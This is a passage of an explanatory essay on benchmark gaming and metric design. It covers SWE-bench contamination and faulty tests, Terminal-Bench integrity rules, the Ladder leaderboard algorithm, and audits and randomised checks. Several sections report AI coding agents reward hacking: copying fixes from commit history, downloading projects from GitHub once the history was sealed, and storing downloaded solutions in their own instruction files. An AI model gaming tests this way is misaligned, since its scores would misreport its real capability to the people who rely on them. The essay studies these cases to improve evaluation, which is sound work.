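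*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an even larger drop for another model, GLM-5.2, which lost 21.48 points under conditions designed to prevent such exploits. The paper adds that copying a patch takes only a few commands, so a model that cheats also looks cheaper to run than it is. A tester could therefore start by reading the transcripts of unusually short successful attempts.

When one exploit is closed, agents can turn to another. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later commit history from the task files. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes agents that tried to download the project from the code-sharing site GitHub once the local history was clean. The AI judges that read transcripts can also fail. Phan and colleagues note that a judge's reliability depends on its ability, the quality of its instructions, and whether text in the transcript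 can manipulate it.

### What the model remembers and what the tests demand

Sealing the history doesn't remove a fix that a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a test for this kind of memorization. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 turns per problem to get each model to reveal details of the task or its fix. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini could recite details of both the task and the fix.

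This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the problems. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have revealed them through its questions, but a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for that. The probe doesn't measure how much the exposure raised scores. OpenAI says it also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't quantify the effect. A tester could estimate it by comparing scores on old and new bugs, if a model trained before either set became public scored equally well on both.

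The same publication reports an audit of the benchmark's tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem involved changing a diagram tool, but the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

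OpenAI chose to audit problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit left the remaining 362 unexamined. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, which is compatible with OpenAI's result if most of the faults are among the problems that models fail.

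Faulty tests of this kind lower the score of a model that doesn't game the benchmark. If no such model could solve the 82 problems, its highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so part of the apparent slowdown could have occurred because few solvable problems were left.

The faults also reward contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can use the function name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. A test designer could use this by planting a few tasks that nobody can pass honestly, since a model that passes many of them has probably seen the answers or looked them up.

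In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After AI agents examined these in depth, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is a narrower category because a broken task can still be solvable.

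Some of the broken tasks on SWE-bench Pro inflate scores because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents found the fault in only 4.1%. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether repairing every task would raise or lower a given model's score.

Even good tests may not measure what software projects need. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The fixes came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after criticism.

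| Finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| An agent copies the fix from the history or the web | Gaming by the model |
| A model recites the fix from memory | Contamination, and gaming by the team if it raised a published score |
| Tests reject correct fixes | A bad metric that makes honest models look worse |
| Tests accept incomplete fixes | A bad metric, open to gaming by models that learn to exploit it |
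| Maintainers would reject half of the passing fixes | A gap between metric and goal, from either cause |

To show that the last gap came from gaming, researchers would have to measure it more than once and find that it widened as developers worked to raise their scores.

### A new benchmark that solved the wrong problem

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. This was a reasonable response to contamination, because OpenAI had run the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

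But using less familiar problems doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answers. In Cursor's experiment, access to the projects' histories and the web raised Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 9.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's remedy addressed what developers put into their training data, whereas this gaming took place during the test.

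The mistake would have been hard to notice at the time because Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, gained almost nothing from the same access. The new benchmark may have worked well for the models then available. The benchmark became easier to game as models got better at searching.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. A tester who suspects that a model is contaminated may seal the history, but this does not remove what the model memorized in training. If the score stays high, the tester may wrongly conclude that the score is genuine.

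OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July because of the broken tasks, a third problem that needs its own remedy. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards for the benchmark, released a checked version in September with 642 public tasks, only 89 fewer than before, according to the software vendor Morph. Scale must have repaired many of the tasks that OpenAI considered broken, or disagreed that they were broken.

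### Two offences on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, penalises gaming by models and by submitters differently. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole, most often by finding the solution on the internet. The model loses the points for that attempt. The update uses "cheating" for a submitter who alters the benchmark to favour an agent or gives the agent information about particular tasks, and in that case Terminal-Bench removes the whole entry.

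Submitters must now provide a full transcript of every attempt that passed. An AI judge reads these for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings. Automatic checks look for altered settings, and the organisers also rely on other users to report cheating.

The cases behind the rules show why one penalty wouldn't suit them all. The company OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. The organisers removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder along with its agent, which it called an accident. The organisers removed that entry too, but invited QuantFlow to submit again. They can correct the leaderboard without settling whether QuantFlow meant to cheat, but the company's explanation could affect whether they let it return.

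A third case falls between the two definitions. An agent from ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several attempts it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The organisers gave those attempts a score of zero and left the entry in place. That attributes the download to the model, although ForgeCode designed the step in which it happened.

OB-1 had also broken the rules before, by changing the time limits. The organisers asked for a new run with the correct limits, and Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 again came first. The rerun showed that the agent hadn't needed the extra time to lead, but it couldn't have revealed the encrypted solutions, which would have helped under any time limit.

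The organisers plan to publish the judge's code so that submitters can check their entries before uploading them. Companies can then correct mistakes early, but a dishonest company can also revise its agent until the judge no longer flags it.

Many of Terminal-Bench's other repairs had nothing to do with gaming. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, such as time or memory limits too tight for a valid solution. Version 4.0 removed eight more tasks, but only two because their solutions had become public. So a change in a model's score between versions doesn't necessarily mean that the organisers caught it cheating.

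### New items and complete records

The main way to tell whether a team gamed a score is to test the finished model on new items, ideally ones as hard as the originals and written by someone else.

A private test set prevents most contamination. For its GDPval benchmark, for example, OpenAI has professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, which it says takes a lot of resources. Every use of a private set still reveals a little about it, so organisers must also limit what they report.

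If a team discloses every run, readers can correct for best-of-N selection, which they still can't do on Chatbot Arena. But this relies on the team to count its informal trials, and nobody outside the team can check that it did.

### The Ladder

Kaggle mainly protects its public leaderboard from exploitation by limiting how often people may upload. The limit must be strict to help much, because halving what an attacker gains by combining random submissions requires cutting uploads to a quarter. *The Ladder* instead proposes revealing less after each upload.

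Its algorithm needs a list of hidden labels and a step size, here 1 percentage point. For each upload, it does the following:

1. It measures the new file's score on the hidden labels.
2. It compares this with the score that the entrant's leaderboard currently displays.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, it rounds the new score to the nearest whole step and displays that.
4. Otherwise, it displays the old score again.

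In this invented run, an entrant uploads seven files.

| Upload | Measured score | Needed for a change | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | Any score | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | Above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | Above 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.9% | Above 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 69.5% | Above 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.6% | Above 72% | 73% |
| 7 | 73.8% | Above 74% | 73% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the entrant that the fourth file was 2.4 points better than the fifth. Here the entrant learns only that neither was a clear improvement. With 4,000 labels, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of the information that the algorithm withholds is noise. But the attacker needs this information. After the first few random files, hardly any will beat the displayed score by a full step, so he can no longer tell which ones did slightly better than chance.

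Blum and Hardt define a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true score of the best file so far. For k uploads and n labels, they prove that with a suitable step this error is very likely to stay below a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This holds however entrants choose their files. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make the error grow at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of uploads and n is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, raising the number of uploads from 100 to 10,000 makes √(k/n) ten times as large but increases the value of the Ladder's formula by only 11%.

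The guarantee is weaker than that comparison suggests. With 1,000 uploads and 4,000 labels, the theorem allows an error of more than 20 points at 95% confidence, whatever the step. The theorem has to cover every strategy, including much cleverer ones than combining random files. In a simulation of that attack, adapted to do better against the Ladder, the displayed score was off by no more than expected from the luckiest of the same number of random files, which is about 2.5 points for 1,000 files. Blum and Hardt also prove that, with k uploads and n labels, no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if entrants choose all their files in advance.

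Organisers may not know which step to use, so the version in the simulation sets its own. It compares the new file with the previous best one label by label, and requires an improvement of more than

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences in error. If two files disagree on 200 of 4,000 labels, the new one must be about 0.35 points better. If they disagree on 1,800, it must be about 1.06 points better. Two similar files share most of their luck, so a smaller difference between them means more. This version has no proof behind it, because the statistical test assumes that the entrant chose the new file without knowing earlier scores.

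Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten of the final ranking, only sixth and eighth place swapped. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not that it prevents real overfitting, since there was little overfitting in that contest.

An entrant with several accounts can bypass the simplest version, which keeps a separate record for each team. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping a record for each rank instead. Neither version can detect a model that saw the test items in training or affect how many variants a company tests on its own computers.

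The Ladder may also help explain why the old image-recognition tests still ranked models correctly after a decade of use. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the last one are in effect following the algorithm.

### A group outside the loop

The bank whose forecasts raised the number of defaults could have discovered this by offering a randomly chosen group of borrowers the basic interest rate, whatever the model predicted for them. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 ordinary borrowers default once the forecasts have settled, but only 10 would without the extra interest. Among 1,000 borrowers in the random group, the bank should therefore see about 100 defaults instead of 200. The standard error is about 9, so luck couldn't explain the difference.

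A police department could likewise send a tenth of its officers to areas chosen at random and update its forecast using only what those officers find. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, those officers will find crime in that ratio regardless of where the other officers are sent. Ensign and colleagues' correction, which worked in simulation, uses the same principle.

Random assignment also provided the clearest evidence on social media and chatbots, including Meta's experiment with hearts. Those experiments measured the effects of a ranking or a reward, but they didn't test whether keeping a permanent group outside the loop prevents gaming. Such a group can prevent gaming only if the operator acts on the group's results.

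The comparison group must be outside the whole feedback loop. Users with a chronological feed are still inside it if they read posts written to do well in the ranked feed. The operator also has to compare the groups by something other than the metric, which OpenAI largely failed to do in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Fairness also matters in some cases. A bank can easily justify charging a random group lower interest. But to learn whether it wrongly rejects people, it would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default, and a default would harm them as well as the bank.

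### Audits, surprise visits and tests that don't count

People in an institution can prepare for a check, so its timing and form matter. Chicago's supervised retest exposed cheating because teachers no longer controlled the answer sheets.

An auditor can often detect falsified records from a small sample. If a hospital falsified 10% of its waiting times, an auditor who checks 30 random records and can recognise a false entry has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the hospital falsified only 1%, the chance falls to 26%. If it instead redefined the start of the wait, the chance is zero, and the auditor would have to time waits directly, starting when ambulances arrive.

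An unannounced visit stops people from preparing to look good for the day. It wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because the cars' software could detect the test on its own. Researchers had to measure the cars' emissions on the road to catch the cheating.

Measures with no reward attached are useful because nobody has a reason to game them. Suppose teachers' pay depends on an exam, and marks in that exam rise by 12 points in three years while marks in a test without consequences rise by 3. Pupils may make less effort in the second test, but that won't affect the comparison if they made just as little effort three years earlier. The extra 9 points may have come from teachers drilling exam questions or changing answers, or from teachers covering the exam's topics better at the expense of other topics.

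Such a measure may not stay free of consequences for long. *Building less-flawed metrics* describes a phonics check for British pupils in their first year of school. Researchers developed and validated it to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools, which gave teachers a reason to prepare pupils for it.

### Manheim's options and their costs

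In *Building less-flawed metrics*, David Manheim discusses four ways to make a metric harder to game before anyone uses it.

| Option | How it hinders gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | Less trust and feedback; people work out the measure over time |
| Randomisation | Gaming one measure pays only some of the time | Rewards depend partly on luck and fit the goal less closely |
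| Several metrics | Neglecting the rest of the job lowers the result | More complexity; each new measure needs its own protection |
| Criteria fixed afterwards | Evaluators can ignore a measure that people gamed | Late feedback, and room for favouritism |

The teacher with 8 hours for two subjects shows how well randomisation can work in principle. If she knows which subject the exam will cover and cares only about the result, she spends all 8 hours on it, and total learning is 2.83. If the school tosses a coin to choose the subject after the teaching ends, her best plan is to spend 4 hours on each, and total learning returns to its maximum of 4. But if she noticed that the school prefers mathematics and came to expect it 80% of the time, she would spend about 7.5 hours on mathematics and half an hour on the other subject, and total learning would fall to 3.43.

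The coin toss also has a drawback for the teacher. If she is better at one subject than the other, her result depends partly on the toss. Manheim warns that people may consider this unfair, and that uncertain rewards motivate them less.

Testing both subjects would remove the element of luck, but it would take more class time. It also wouldn't stop a teacher from correcting the answer sheets, since she can correct two sets as easily as one. Manheim makes this point about adding exams in general. Adding metrics counters the neglect of unmeasured work, but it can't stop an exploit that works on all of them.

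When an evaluator chooses the criteria after the work is done, people have a reason not to game any one measure, because the evaluator may discard it. But the evaluator can also choose whichever measure favours a friend. Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party make the choice, and limiting it to setting the weights or dropping parts of a list that everyone has seen. Announcing in advance that a coin toss will decide goes further, because it leaves the evaluator no choice to abuse.

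Manheim also suggests setting a standard instead of rewarding ever higher values, which reduces the optimisation pressure. But a standard can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could fly, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible. The suggestion that takes the least effort is to ask how people would game a metric before adopting it. Manheim supports his advice with examples but has not tested the options against one another.

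### Secrecy and accountability

Keeping a metric secret causes the hardest conflict, because people who can't see it can't check whether it is fair or correct. Manheim notes that the law sometimes requires transparency. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a score may need to know how the institution calculated it in order to challenge the decision.

Computer security has long had the same dispute. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but argue that relying on secrecy is risky because it gives a false sense of safety and keeps out people who would find and report faults. Security researchers commonly report a fault privately, then publish it once the developers have had time to fix it.

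The comparison with metrics is imperfect because software can remain safe after everyone has read its code, while an exam is useless once pupils have seen the questions. But an examiner can still publish the subject, the marking rules and the method of choosing questions, and keep only the questions secret. Cryptographers similarly publish a cipher and hide only the key.

SWE-bench illustrates the trade-off between public and private problems. Its public problems ended up in training data, but outsiders could inspect them, and one audited all of SWE-bench Pro. If the problems had been private, only the organisers could have noticed that a test required a function name nobody had mentioned. Organisers can get some of the benefits of each approach by keeping a set private for a limited time, then publishing it with the tests and the models' answers. Outsiders would still find the faults only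 after companies had advertised the scores.
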